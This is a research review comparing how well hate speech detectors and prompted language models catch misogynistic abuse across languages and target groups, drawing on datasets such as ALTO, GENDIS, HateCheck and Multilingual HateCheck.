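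Debevc and colleagues call these effects modest compared with the differences between target groups, but they measured the effects as changes in probability and the group differences in AUC, which aren't directly comparable. A shift of 0.13 could still push many borderline posts over a threshold. The effects are also averages over all ten groups, so there is no separate result for how personas change the detection of hate against women.

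The results by group come only from the prompts without a persona. Average AUC was lowest for women, at 0.57, compared with about 0.65 for men and 0.69 for LGBTQ+ people. Random guessing gives 0.50. The largest Gemma model detected 59% of the hateful posts about women but, judging from its precision, also flagged about 46% of the harmless posts in the same test.

Several other groups scored nearly as low as women, including Black people at 0.58, so women's exact rank at the bottom means little. The 0.08 gap between women and men is harder to dismiss as chance. Each group's score for each model comes from almost 40,000 predictions, but these are repeated judgements of the same 1,332 posts. Even if they counted as only 1,332 independent judgements, the standard error of a single AUC would be about 0.016.

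The models did poorly on posts about women in both this experiment and Feng's, whether the researchers changed the pretraining text, used different models or replaced fine-tuning with prompting. Results for other groups were less consistent. For example, the fine-tuned RoBERTa models were fairly accurate on posts about Black people, but the prompted models were not. One plausible explanation for the consistently low scores on posts about women is that these posts are unusually difficult to classify or have unreliable labels. The two experiments can't confirm this because they used the same dataset.

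### Sexism and languages other than English

None of these researchers changed how the pretraining text treats women while keeping its other features similar. To do that, they could train one copy of a model on posts from misogynistic forums and another on equally abusive posts about something else. If errors on posts about women changed only with the first copy, misogyny in the text would be a much more convincing explanation than toxicity in general.

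*LCT-1 at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), an entry in a competition on detecting online sexism, combined additional pretraining with multi-task learning, in which a model learns several related tasks together. The goal was to improve sexism detection rather than to measure how pretraining text changes the gap between women and other groups, but additional pretraining could be used for both.

All four experiments described in detail above tested hate speech or toxicity detection only in English. Debevc and colleagues gave their political questionnaire in 14 languages but kept the hate speech test to English because more languages would have required far more computation and suitable datasets are few. A brief search found no multilingual experiment that varies the pretraining text and then measures errors in detecting hate speech against women, although one may exist.

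Changing the pretraining text could test whether bias in one language affects detection in another. Researchers could pretrain one copy of a multilingual model on additional sexist English text and another on comparable neutral text, then fine-tune both on the same Swahili posts. If the first detector missed more abuse of women in Swahili, the English text must have affected it through the parameters the languages share. An experiment that filtered abuse out of the pretraining text would be harder to interpret, because a toxicity classifier that works better in English than in Swahili would leave more abuse in the Swahili text.

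## Comparisons of detectors across languages

Because there are no multilingual pretraining experiments, the evidence about differences between languages comes from comparing finished detectors. A detector could score lower in one language for at least four reasons, and the score alone doesn't show which ones apply. Its language model may have seen little text in that language, or text with more bias against women. Researchers may have had few labelled posts for fine-tuning, or people may write in slang and dialect that the model doesn't know.

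### English, Italian and Spanish

Early work on misogyny outside English concentrated on Italian and Spanish, because the organisers of two research competitions released labelled tweets in both languages in 2018. Muti and Barrón-Cedeño (2022), in *A Checkpoint on Multilingual Misogyny Identification*, used those tweets and a similar English set to compare single-language BERT models with mBERT. They had between 3,300 and 4,000 training tweets per language, roughly half of them misogynous. These are the F1 scores:

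| Model and training tweets | English test | Spanish test | Italian test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language BERT, same language as test | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| mBERT, English | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| mBERT, Spanish | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| mBERT, Italian | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| mBERT, all three languages | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The single-language models did best, but not by much. When mBERT had training tweets in the test language, it scored six points lower than they did in English, four points lower in Spanish and the same in Italian. Scores fell much further when the training tweets included none in the test language. The English-trained detector had an F1 of 0.17 on Italian tweets. Since about half of the test tweets were misogynous, this means it missed at least 80% of the misogynous ones.

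English has more pretraining text than any other language, but its scores are the lowest of the three, probably because the English tweets were harder to classify or less consistently labelled. Scores on separately collected test sets therefore can't be used to rank languages by how well detectors protect women.

The two kinds of model also shared many mistakes. In English, the single-language model flagged 543 tweets and the mBERT model trained on all three languages flagged 541. Both flagged 438 of the same tweets, 131 of which were harmless. The errors of both models often contained the words "woman", "women" and "hysterical". In Italian, both models wrongly flagged posts by women who wrote happily about their own bodies or jokingly applied a slur to themselves. Since the single-language model made these errors too, multilingual pretraining can't be the main reason for them.

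### Why transfer is worse for misogyny

A detector trained in one language can work fairly well in another for some kinds of hate speech and badly for misogyny. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, fine-tuned mBERT on tweets and Facebook posts about either women or immigrants. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless ones:

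| Test posts | Trained on the same language | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, about women | 0.808 | 0.449 |
| Italian, about immigrants | 0.777 | 0.590 |
| Spanish, about women | 0.839 | 0.546 |
| Spanish, about immigrants | 0.630 | 0.633 |

In Italian, switching to English training data lowered detection scores by 36 points for hate speech against women and 19 points for hate speech against immigrants. In Spanish, it lowered scores by 29 points for women and did not lower them for immigrants. A general weakness in Italian or Spanish can't explain the difference between the two targets, because the same pretrained model was used for both.

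Nozza traced many of the errors to swearing. The Italian exclamation "porca puttana" combines "pig" and "whore", but people use it to express frustration, for example when a washing machine breaks. It appeared in 276 of the 1,000 Italian test tweets about women, and annotators labelled all 276 harmless. A detector trained on English and Spanish flagged them all, apparently because it interpreted the phrase literally. When tweets with a similar phrase are included, it classified only 9 of 294 correctly, compared with 291 for a detector trained on Italian.

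The transferred detector misclassified 285 of 1,000 tweets for this one reason, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 71.5%. The effect would be smaller on a live platform, because the dataset was collected by keyword search and contains an unusual amount of swearing. Removing the expressions raised the English-trained detector's Italian score from 0.449 to 0.662, recovering more than half of the loss. The score for transfer from Italian to Spanish rose only from 0.463 to 0.479, so other factors must matter there.

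Adding very few labelled examples partly fixed the problem. Nozza added 1% of the Italian training data, about 25 tweets, to the English and Spanish data, and the Italian score rose from 0.440 to 0.660. Adding about 29 Spanish tweets raised the Spanish score from 0.603 to 0.702.

Muti and Barrón-Cedeño's English-trained detector made the opposite error and missed most of the misogyny. Spanish training data may explain the difference. Training on misogynous Spanish tweets that contain "puta" could make a detector more likely to flag the Italian "puttana" than training only on English would, though neither teaches it how Italians use the word.

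### Transfer among 14 languages

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, tested transfer on a much larger scale, though for hate speech in general. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on each of 14 languages and tested every copy on all 14. Linguistic similarity was the best predictor of successful transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Differences in the amount of hateful training data correlated only weakly with the results (−0.19).

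Similarity between languages leaves much of the variation in how well detectors transfer unexplained. A detector trained on Indonesian scored 79 out of 100 on Persian, an unrelated language, while one trained on Persian scored 80. Indonesian had more than four times as many training posts as Persian, which may have compensated for the difference between the languages.

Combining all 14 languages in one training set raised scores by 2 points for English and 5 for Spanish but lowered them by 16 each for Persian and Malay. Giving each language an equal share still left Persian 13 points and Malay 15 points below their single-language scores. Training on smaller groups of languages that had transferred well to one another avoided these losses and raised scores by about 3 points on average. However, Bokaei and colleagues chose the groups after seeing the transfer results, so the gain might be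 smaller for new languages.

These detectors all started from the same pretrained model, so multilingual pretraining alone can't explain the losses in Persian and Malay. The losses must come from the combined labels or the fine-tuning. Different researchers created the datasets, and a post that counts as hateful in one might not in another.

In some of the examples concerning women, a detector trained on Spanish recognised Chinese posts that combined "feminist" with an obvious insult. It missed a post that discredited women with a historical allusion blaming the family of an emperor's consort for ruining his reputation. A detector trained on Korean did better on such posts. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared cultural references helped, but they based this on reading selected examples and did not measure the effect.

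### Arabic, African French and Swahili

ALTO, the dataset by Zhang and colleagues, gives the most direct comparison of how detectors handle abuse of women in less-studied languages. Partner organisations in Jordan, West Africa and Kenya ran tiplines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger where people could forward abuse they had seen. Participation was uneven, so the team also searched X for keywords the partners had chosen. Together, the tiplines and searches produced about 19,000 items.

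The team could afford to label only about 1,000 per language. After two rounds of labelling, they fine-tuned a model on the results and used it to choose further posts, favouring those that were unusual or that left the model uncertain. They measured uncertainty with normalised entropy:

E(x) = −Σ p_i log p_i / log K

Here p_i is the model's probability for category i, and K is the number of categories. With two categories, a post with a 50% predicted probability of being abusive scores 1, and one with a 95% probability scores 0.29. This approach saves work and exposes annotators to less abuse. It also increases the share of hard cases in ALTO.

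The experiments used 2,117 posts on which the annotators largely agreed or an expert had settled the label. The table gives recall, with F1 in brackets:

| Detector | Levantine Arabic | African French | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, larger | 62% (0.73) | 68% (0.66) | 39% (0.52) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, smaller | 64% (0.72) | 73% (0.68) | 43% (0.50) |
| Learning from the Worst, on English translations | 67% (0.69) | 64% (0.62) | 47% (0.50) |
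| Perspective API | 69% (0.72) | 75% (0.64) | not supported |
| Fine-tuned, one language | 80% (0.82) | 79% (0.74) | 78% (0.68) |
| Fine-tuned, multilingual | 84% (0.75) | 88% (0.70) | 82% (0.67) |

Every ready-made detector missed more than half of the abuse in Swahili. This could be partly due to a different mix of abuse, since only the Swahili data contained doxxing. But even among derogatory posts, which attack women openly, the larger OpenAI model missed 56% in Swahili and 35% in Arabic. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 34 percentage points.

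Covert abuse was hard to detect in all three languages. ALTO's animosity category includes stereotypes, condescension and backhanded compliments. The ready-made detectors missed 50% to 66% of it in Arabic, 40% to 48% in French, and 33% to 62% in Swahili. In Swahili they missed even more of the posts that objectify women, 65% to 80%, although there were only 20 of these. Translation may have removed some of the clues, because annotators who checked 20 translations per language noticed that recent or covert expressions often lost their meaning.

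### What fine-tuning gained and cost

Fine-tuning doubled recall in Swahili relative to the larger OpenAI model, from 39% to 78%. Its effect on harmless posts was less encouraging. These are the shares of harmless gendered posts that three of the detectors flagged:

| Detector | Levantine Arabic | African French | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, larger | 12% | 54% | 19% |
| Fine-tuned, one language | 23% | 45% | 66% |
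| Fine-tuned, multilingual | 59% | 79% | 75% |

French was the only language in which single-language fine-tuning both caught more abuse and flagged fewer harmless gendered posts. In Swahili it more than tripled the false alarms. One possible explanation is that about 73% of ALTO's gendered Swahili posts are labelled abusive, compared with 65% in Arabic and 59% in French, so a detector can do well on the Swahili data by flagging almost any post that mentions women. The training procedure also penalised missed abusive posts several times as heavily as false alarms, which makes a detector more likely to flag posts.

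In Arabic, the multilingual detector caught about 11 more abusive posts than the single-language detector but wrongly flagged about 49 more harmless gendered posts. In French, it caught about 35 more abusive posts and wrongly flagged about 95 more harmless gendered ones. Its F1 score was significantly lower than the single-language detector's in Arabic and French, and practically the same in Swahili.

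Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that multilingual pretraining loses nuance, is plausible, but the detectors also differed in other ways. The multilingual model was larger than at least the Swahili model, had a lower learning rate, and was fine-tuned on the labels of all three languages together. The Arabic model had been pretrained on tweets, which is an advantage on posts from X. The "single-language" Swahili detector was built on a model adapted to 17 African languages, so the Swahili experiment compares two multilingual models.

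The pattern also depends on the test. The older French datasets contained only 26 abusive posts, of which the multilingual detector caught 10 and the French one 14. All the fine-tuned detectors used the same threshold, 0.5. A fairer comparison would set the thresholds so that both detectors caught the same share of abusive posts, and then count the harmless posts each one flagged.

### India, Kenya and Nigeria

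For *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 9,600 YouTube comments from channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three annotators from the relevant country first decided whether each comment referred to gender, and then whether it did so negatively, positively or neutrally. The negative category is wider than hate speech against women, since it includes attacks on men and rules about how "real men" behave. Separating the two questions is still useful, because a detector can correctly identify a comment as being about women but misclassify its attitude toward them.

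Detectors found the second question harder, especially outside English. The scores below are macro-F1 for telling negative, positive and neutral comments apart. SetFit is a method that trains a model to give comments with the same label similar internal representations, and gpt-5-nano is a small OpenAI model that the team prompted without examples:

| Detector | English | Local languages | Mixed languages | Other languages |
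|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit, fine-tuned | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| gpt-5-nano, prompted | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

English scored highest within each country too, so differences between countries don't fully explain the gap. The language categories are approximate because gpt-5-nano assigned them. Some annotators relied on translation tools for languages they didn't know, and any resulting labeling errors would lower the scores outside English.

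Detectors transferred poorly between countries. SetFit scored 0.70 on this task when Koch and colleagues trained and tested it on different comments from the same country. When they trained it on comments from the other two countries instead, it scored 0.47, despite having more than twice as many training comments.

They also allowed SetFit, a fairly cheap detector, to perform almost as well as gpt-5.4, a larger and much more expensive OpenAI model. On negative comments alone, SetFit had an F1 of 0.76, gpt-5.4 had 0.77, and an ordinary toxicity classifier had 0.35.

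Other Indian results also provide little evidence about individual languages. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) contains tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English that women and LGBTQIA+ experts in South Asia labelled for gendered abuse. In a competition based on that dataset, the best system reached an F1 of 0.616 (Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection*). Only two teams submitted systems, both using methods that predate BERT, and the organisers reported a single score for all three languages combined. Adding outside datasets lowered the winning team's score to 0.572, which again suggests that more labels don't help if they come from an unsuitable source. *GS_DravidianLangTech@2025* (2025), a competition entry on abuse of women, cites work on Tamil in which older statistical classifiers beat a pretrained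 model at distinguishing types of abuse because each type had so few examples.

Many Indians write Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, wrote pairs of Hinglish sentences in which one insults a woman with a slur and the other says that calling her that is wrong. On 72 such pairs, the best of five simple classifiers flagged none of the condemnations but missed 14 of the insults. A frontier language model classified all the sentences correctly. The sentences come from a small set of templates, though, and real comments are much messier.

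### Separating the four causes

Scarce labelled data is the easiest cause to test, because researchers can keep the language and the pretrained model fixed and change only the labelled data. Gajewska (2026) did this with two Polish models in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*. Fine-tuned on 800 posts labelled for harmful language in general, Polish BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.875 on similar posts but only 0.568 on misogyny. Training on 693 comments labelled for misogyny raised its misogyny score to 0.753. The same change raised HerBERT's score from 0.507 to 0.760.

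The right labels thus made a large difference without any change in pretraining. However, those labels did not separate misogyny from topic. The misogyny comments all came from Facebook discussions of one celebrity controversy and the general posts came from a different site, so the detectors may have learned the topic along with the abuse. Two language models supplied most of the labels, and an expert who independently labelled 100 comments agreed with the better model on 79. A multilingual model's results on Nozza's 25 Italian tweets are consistent with the Polish results.

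The effect of the amount of pretraining text is harder to isolate. When Nozza replaced mBERT with XLM-R, which was pretrained on far more text, the score for transfer from English to Italian rose from 0.449 to 0.604. Better pretraining probably helped, but the models differ in other ways, and XLM-R scored higher still, 0.806, when trained on Italian. The GENDIS team gave gpt-5-nano no labelled comments, so a shortage of labels in their dataset can't explain why it did worse outside English. Possible explanations include too little pretraining text, harder comments, unfamiliar slang and unreliable labels.

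Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower fine-tuned scores in Swahili to a lack of pretraining text, reasoning that the three languages had similar amounts of training data. The amounts are similar in ALTO, but the team also trained on older datasets. With those included, the training data contained about 650 abusive posts in Arabic, 420 in French and 210 in Swahili. The shortage of labelled abusive posts in Swahili is therefore an equally good explanation for the lower scores.

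Comparing countries that share a language can reveal the influence of slang and local context. In *HateDay*, which covers all hate speech, Perspective's average precision (a summary of precision across thresholds) was 42.9% on tweets from India, 12.3% on those from the United States and 9.1% on those from Kenya, all countries where English is the main language of Twitter. However, hateful posts were about eight times as common in the Indian sample as in the Kenyan one, which by itself raises precision. Differences in how common hate speech is also affect the dataset's comparison of languages, where the best detectors averaged 23.1% for European languages and 9.3% for the others. Results were about the same for English (10.1%) and Arabic (10.2%).

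Detection depends on grammar and social convention as well as vocabulary. *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors* (Steinborn, Maronikolakis and Schütze, 2023), a study of Japanese and Korean language models, found that politeness forms associated with gender can affect abuse detectors.

None of these designs isolates the effect of gender bias in the pretraining text. Nozza suspects that such bias contributes to the errors but didn't measure it, and audits of multilingual models differ on which languages show the most stereotyping. A language with little pretraining text usually has few labelled posts too, so a detector's low score in that language isn't evidence of gender bias in particular.

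A comparison with another target group would at least show whether the problem is specific to women:

extra gap in Swahili = false-negative gap in Swahili − false-negative gap in English

Suppose a detector misses 60% of the hate against women and 58% of the hate against an ethnic group in Swahili, and 30% and 28% in English. The difference between the two targets is 2 points in both languages, so the extra gap is zero and the detector is worse in Swahili for both. If it missed only 40% of the hate against the ethnic group in Swahili, the extra gap would be 18 points, and its overall weakness in Swahili wouldn't fully explain how much hate against women it missed. This comparison requires all four sets of posts to be equally difficult, which is why researchers sometimes use matched sentences such as those in Multilingual HateCheck. ALTO can't be used to calculate the extra gap because it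 contains no hate speech against a comparison group.

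## Tests that change only the group named in a sentence

Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) point out in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* that posts about different groups vary in topic, style and vocabulary, so a raw gap in error rates between groups doesn't isolate the effect of the group.

In an identity swap test, the tester writes a template such as "I hate [GROUP]", fills in "women", "Muslims" and other groups, and runs the detector on every version. If it flags "I hate Muslims" but not "I hate women", the group's name must be the reason, because nothing else changed. Templates can also reveal false alarms. For example, Park and colleagues found in 2018 that a detector classified "You are a good woman" as sexist.

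### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created *HateCheck*, the English test on which most later ones build. They interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and used their answers and earlier research to choose 29 skills to test. Eighteen involve recognising hateful text, such as threats and dehumanising insults. The other 11 involve not flagging harmless text that resembles hate, such as abuse quoted to condemn it.

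The swap only works if the sentence is equally clear for every group, so the team had five trained annotators check each version. The team dropped a whole template if fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label for any of its sentences. At least four annotators therefore judged each remaining hateful sentence about women to be hateful.

HateCheck has 421 templates that exist in identical form for seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. The team ran them through four detectors. Two were copies of BERT fine-tuned on different collections of labelled tweets, one by Davidson and colleagues and one by Founta and colleagues. The others were Perspective, using its score for attacks on identity, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each classified correctly:

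| Group named | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

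The first BERT detector made about twice as many errors on sentences about women as on the same sentences about any other group. The errors include both missed hate and false alarms, but most of the templates are hateful, which limits how many can be false alarms. The detector classified 147 of the 421 sentences about women correctly. Even if all 147 were hateful, it missed at least 55% of the hateful sentences about women. For every other group, it missed at most 40% of the hateful sentences, even if all its errors were missed hate.

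The commercial tools' even scores across groups are not very reassuring, because both tools did little better than a detector that gives every sentence the same label. SiftNinja barely beat the 22.8% that a detector would score by never flagging anything. It treated women like other groups only because it missed nearly all hate against everyone. Perspective's 80% is only a little above the 77.2% that a detector would score by flagging every sentence.

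The two BERT detectors started from the same pretrained model, yet one was 34 points more accurate than the other on sentences about disabled people. Fine-tuning must explain much of that difference. Both did poorly on sentences about women, which could come from BERT's pretraining or from something the two collections of labelled tweets share.

Like the balanced test set described earlier, HateCheck leaves out abuse that only makes sense when aimed at women. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding misogynistic tropes to future tests, but testing those tropes would require a different kind of comparison.

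### Lower scores for the same words

Accuracy doesn't change when a detector rates a sentence about women as less hateful but still flags it, so Jin and colleagues used the scores themselves. They gave a detector all seven versions of each of 333 HateCheck templates, then subtracted the template's median score from each of its seven scores. If "I hate women" scores 0.70 and the median for that template is 0.80, the result for women is −0.10. The detector's bias towards a group is the average of that group's results over all the templates.

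The tested models were HateBERT and ToxDect, which are both fine-tuned English models, Perspective, and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's Llama trained to judge whether content is safe. All gave lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people and higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims. ToxDect had the largest bias, although its makers had trained it specifically to reduce bias.

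The same detectors then classified GPT-HateCheck, a set of more natural sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote separately for each group. These are the percentages of hateful sentences that they caught:

| Detector | Women | Disabled people | Immigrants | Muslims | Average of seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 59 | 61 | 76 | 85 | 76 |
| ToxDect | 25 | 23 | 36 | 97 | 56 |
| Perspective | 62 | 55 | 58 | 95 | 78 |
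| Llama Guard 3, smaller | 79 | 76 | 81 | 95 | 86 |
| Llama Guard 3, larger | 83 | 93 | 79 | 99 | 92 |

Recall for women was below average in every case. Perspective's 62% may differ from its even results on HateCheck because HateCheck's sentences are so blunt that most probably score far above the threshold whichever group they name. If the word "women" lowers the score slightly, that changes the classification only when a sentence is close to the threshold, as subtler sentences more often are.

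The sentences in GPT-HateCheck differ between groups in more than the group's name, so some of this gap could come from those other differences. To see how much the name contributed, Jin and colleagues corrected each score for the bias they had measured on the templates. Perspective's recall for women rose from 62% to 78%, while its precision fell only from 98% to 95%. The correction barely affected ToxDect and Llama Guard, whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1.

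### Ten languages and their grammar

Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the test to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish in *Multilingual HateCheck*. One native speaker per language, each with experience in hate speech research or annotation, adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally. Together they produced 36,582 sentences. Each language has seven target groups, chosen to suit local conditions and always including women.

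Grammar makes the swap harder outside English. The German for "the Jew" is "der Jude" as the subject of a sentence but "den Juden" as its object, so a single blank that accepts any group name would produce ungrammatical sentences. The team's templates specify the gender, number and case that each blank requires.

Changing the group sometimes requires changing other words too. In French, "Women are disgusting" is "Les femmes sont dégoûtantes", while the version about Muslims ends in "dégoûtants". A detector could react to the adjective's ending as well as to the noun. The French test therefore isolates the effect of the group's name slightly less well than the English one, although the rest of the sentence means the same.

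To demonstrate the test, Röttger and colleagues used a version of XLM-R with additional pretraining on 198 million tweets in more than 30 languages. They fine-tuned it on labelled tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, then tested it in all ten languages. They report results by group for three of them, as macro-F1 out of 100:

| Group named | French | Italian | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.9 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
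| Immigrants | 66.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Muslims | 66.2 | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| Trans people | 65.4 | 67.6 | 71.0 |
| Disabled people | 61.2 | 64.4 | 72.6 |
| Black people | 61.5 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| Gay people | 56.4 | 68.2 | 70.3 |

Women have the highest score in French and Mandarin and the second highest in Italian, the reverse of the English BERT results. The labelled data may explain this, because the Spanish tweets came from a competition on hate speech against women and immigrants, the two groups with the highest scores in all three languages. If so, what the model learned about these groups from Spanish labels carried over even to Mandarin, for which it had no labelled examples.

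However, a high macro-F1 doesn't prove that the detector missed less hate against women. This detector flagged far too many harmless sentences, so a group could score higher overall if its name made the detector less likely to flag a sentence. Suppose a test has 300 hateful and 100 harmless sentences per group. For Muslims, the detector misses 30 hateful sentences and wrongly flags 70 harmless ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.61. For women, it misses 60 hateful sentences, twice as many, but wrongly flags only 40 harmless ones, so its macro-F1 is higher, at 0.69.

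The French results need extra caution because at least two of the three annotators disagreed with the expert's label for 21% of the French sentences, compared with less than 1% of the Italian ones. The experts attributed most disagreements to annotators' mistakes, and the team kept the sentences.

Differences between languages are also hard to interpret, because the sentences aren't exact translations. The detector recognised 81% of positive statements about the groups as harmless in Italian but only 40% in Hindi. It could be over-flagging Hindi in general, and the published figures don't show whether it flagged statements about women more or less often than the rest.

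### Later tests in other languages and systems

Newer test sets cover more languages but rarely report separate results for women. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) found that Hindi detectors were biased towards specific target communities. *SGHateCheck* (2024) covers Singlish, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. The average F1 of its fine-tuned models ranged from 0.389 for older people to 0.532 for Muslims.

Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese in *SEAHateCheck*. Of the 12 models they tested, OpenAI's o3 had the highest F1 in all four languages (80 to 89 out of 100). Most models did well on religion and ethnicity but had lower and less consistent scores on a category that combines gender with sexuality. This combined category could hide a problem in how models handle sentences about women. In the English tests, detectors gave higher scores to sentences about gay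 people and lower scores to the same sentences about women, so an average of the two would look normal.

A much larger English test has the same difficulty. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) combined 125 group names with hateful, neutral and positive phrases to make more than 1.3 million sentences, then ran them through seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Scores for the hateful sentences averaged 0.77 out of 1 for gender, close to race (0.79) and above religion (0.74). But the gender average covers nine groups, and the full list of groups includes slurs, which tend to raise scores, so the average is weak evidence of how the systems score sentences that simply name women.

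Template sentences are also artificial. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used language models to replace the group named in existing Dutch posts, which produced 15,175 new posts with one set of instructions and 21,562 with another. This method keeps more of the variety of real language than templates do, but some of the new posts may not make sense. For example, an insult about pregnancy may stop making sense when the model replaces "women" with "pensioners".

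### The same sentences in four prompted models

The most detailed recent test of detecting hate speech against women is *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, in which Wang and Song (2026) reused HateCheck's 421 shared templates. In September 2026 they ran all of HateCheck on four prompted models that suit large labelling jobs: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The prompt asked for a label ("hateful" or "non-hateful"), a confidence score and a brief reason, but did not define hate speech.

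They measured each group's excess error, which is how much more often a model gets a sentence wrong for that group than for the other six:

Δ_g = (1/|T|) Σ_t [ e_tg − (1/6) Σ_{h≠g} e_th ]

Here T is the set of templates, and e_tg is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average error for the other six groups on the same template. The calculation is separate for hateful templates, where errors are misses, and harmless templates, where errors are false alarms.

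Here is an invented example with three hateful templates:

| Template | Women | Other six groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | missed (1) | none missed (0) | +1 |
| B | missed (1) | all six missed (1) | 0 |
| C | caught (0) | three missed (0.5) | −0.5 |

The differences add up to 0.5, and dividing by three gives an excess of about 0.17, or 17 percentage points. Template B adds nothing to this sum because it is equally hard for every group.

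The results for women were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column gives the share of hateful templates for which changing the group changed the model's answer:

| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Excess false-negative rate for women, in points | Answer changed with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 6.2% |
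| GLM | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 2.2% |
| MiniMax | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 0.9% |

Hy4 missed nearly one in ten of the hateful sentences about women, compared with an average of about one in a hundred for the other groups. It missed some very obvious ones, such as "Women are just so sickening." Immigrants were the only other group with a clear excess of misses, at 2.9 points, also with Hy4.

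Overall accuracy barely reflects these gaps. A miss rate 8.3 points higher on 325 templates means about 27 more missed sentences out of the 2,563 hateful ones in the whole test, which lowers balanced accuracy by only half a point. MiniMax had the smallest gap for women but the lowest balanced accuracy of the four models, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because Wang and Song resampled the templates as if they were independent. Hy4 tended to miss a sentence and its misspelled version together, so one weakness could count several times. Nine of its 32 misses on women were misspelled variants.

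Wang and Song describe the gap as a structural weakness that has persisted since the BERT detectors. This claim goes further than their results, since one of their four models showed no clear gap and another showed only a small one. Even Hy4's gap is much smaller than the first BERT detector's, which missed more than half of the hateful sentences about women.

### The reasons that the models gave

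When the models missed hate speech against women, their explanations often treated the hatred as a personal matter. Hy4 flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech based on gender identity. It did not flag the same sentence about women, with the explanation "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". GLM labeled "I really am just going to murder that woman" a hyperbolic expression of frustration, but labeled the version about a trans person an explicit threat and hateful.

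Wang and Song counted such cases by searching the models' reasons for set phrases. When Hy4, DeepSeek or GLM missed a sentence about women, 56% to 73% of the reasons contained a phrase denying that it targeted a group or describing it as personal. When the same models correctly flagged the sentence for another group, at most 7% contained such a phrase. A model treated the sentence about women as personal but mentioned protected status for another group in 22 of 30 templates for Hy4, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

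The search may exaggerate the contrast because it counted phrases such as "toward a woman" as personalising, while the published description lists no equivalent phrase for a Muslim or an immigrant. The examples suggest the pattern is real, though its exact size depends on the phrases chosen.

The reasons the models gave may also not be the real ones. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so a model answering in that order had already produced its label when it wrote the explanation. And all four models flagged some abuse of individuals, such as "She should be killed," that HateCheck counts as harmless because it doesn't attack a group. If they labelled abuse harmless because it was aimed at one person, they should have labelled that sentence harmless too.

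The reasons still matter because a human moderator may see them. A moderator who reads that a post expresses personal dislike may be less likely to overrule the model. Sending moderators only low-confidence decisions would not solve the problem either, since the models were about as confident in their errors on women as in those on other groups.

### Adding a definition to the prompt

The gap may exist because the prompt didn't define hate speech. Without a definition, a model might not count sex as a protected characteristic. Wang and Song tested this by adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex and gender identity, to the prompt and running the shared templates again.

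The gap for women narrowed somewhat but didn't close. Hy4's excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and GLM's from 1.6 to 1.5. Neither of the two larger changes was statistically significant. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so the definition could have removed most of its gap or none of it. The explanations kept the same pattern, and Hy4 still gave a personalising reason for 20 of its 27 remaining misses.

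Adding HateCheck's definition raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had caught without the definition, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. Hy4 evidently used the definition, so its continued misses for women can't be due to ignoring the added text altogether.

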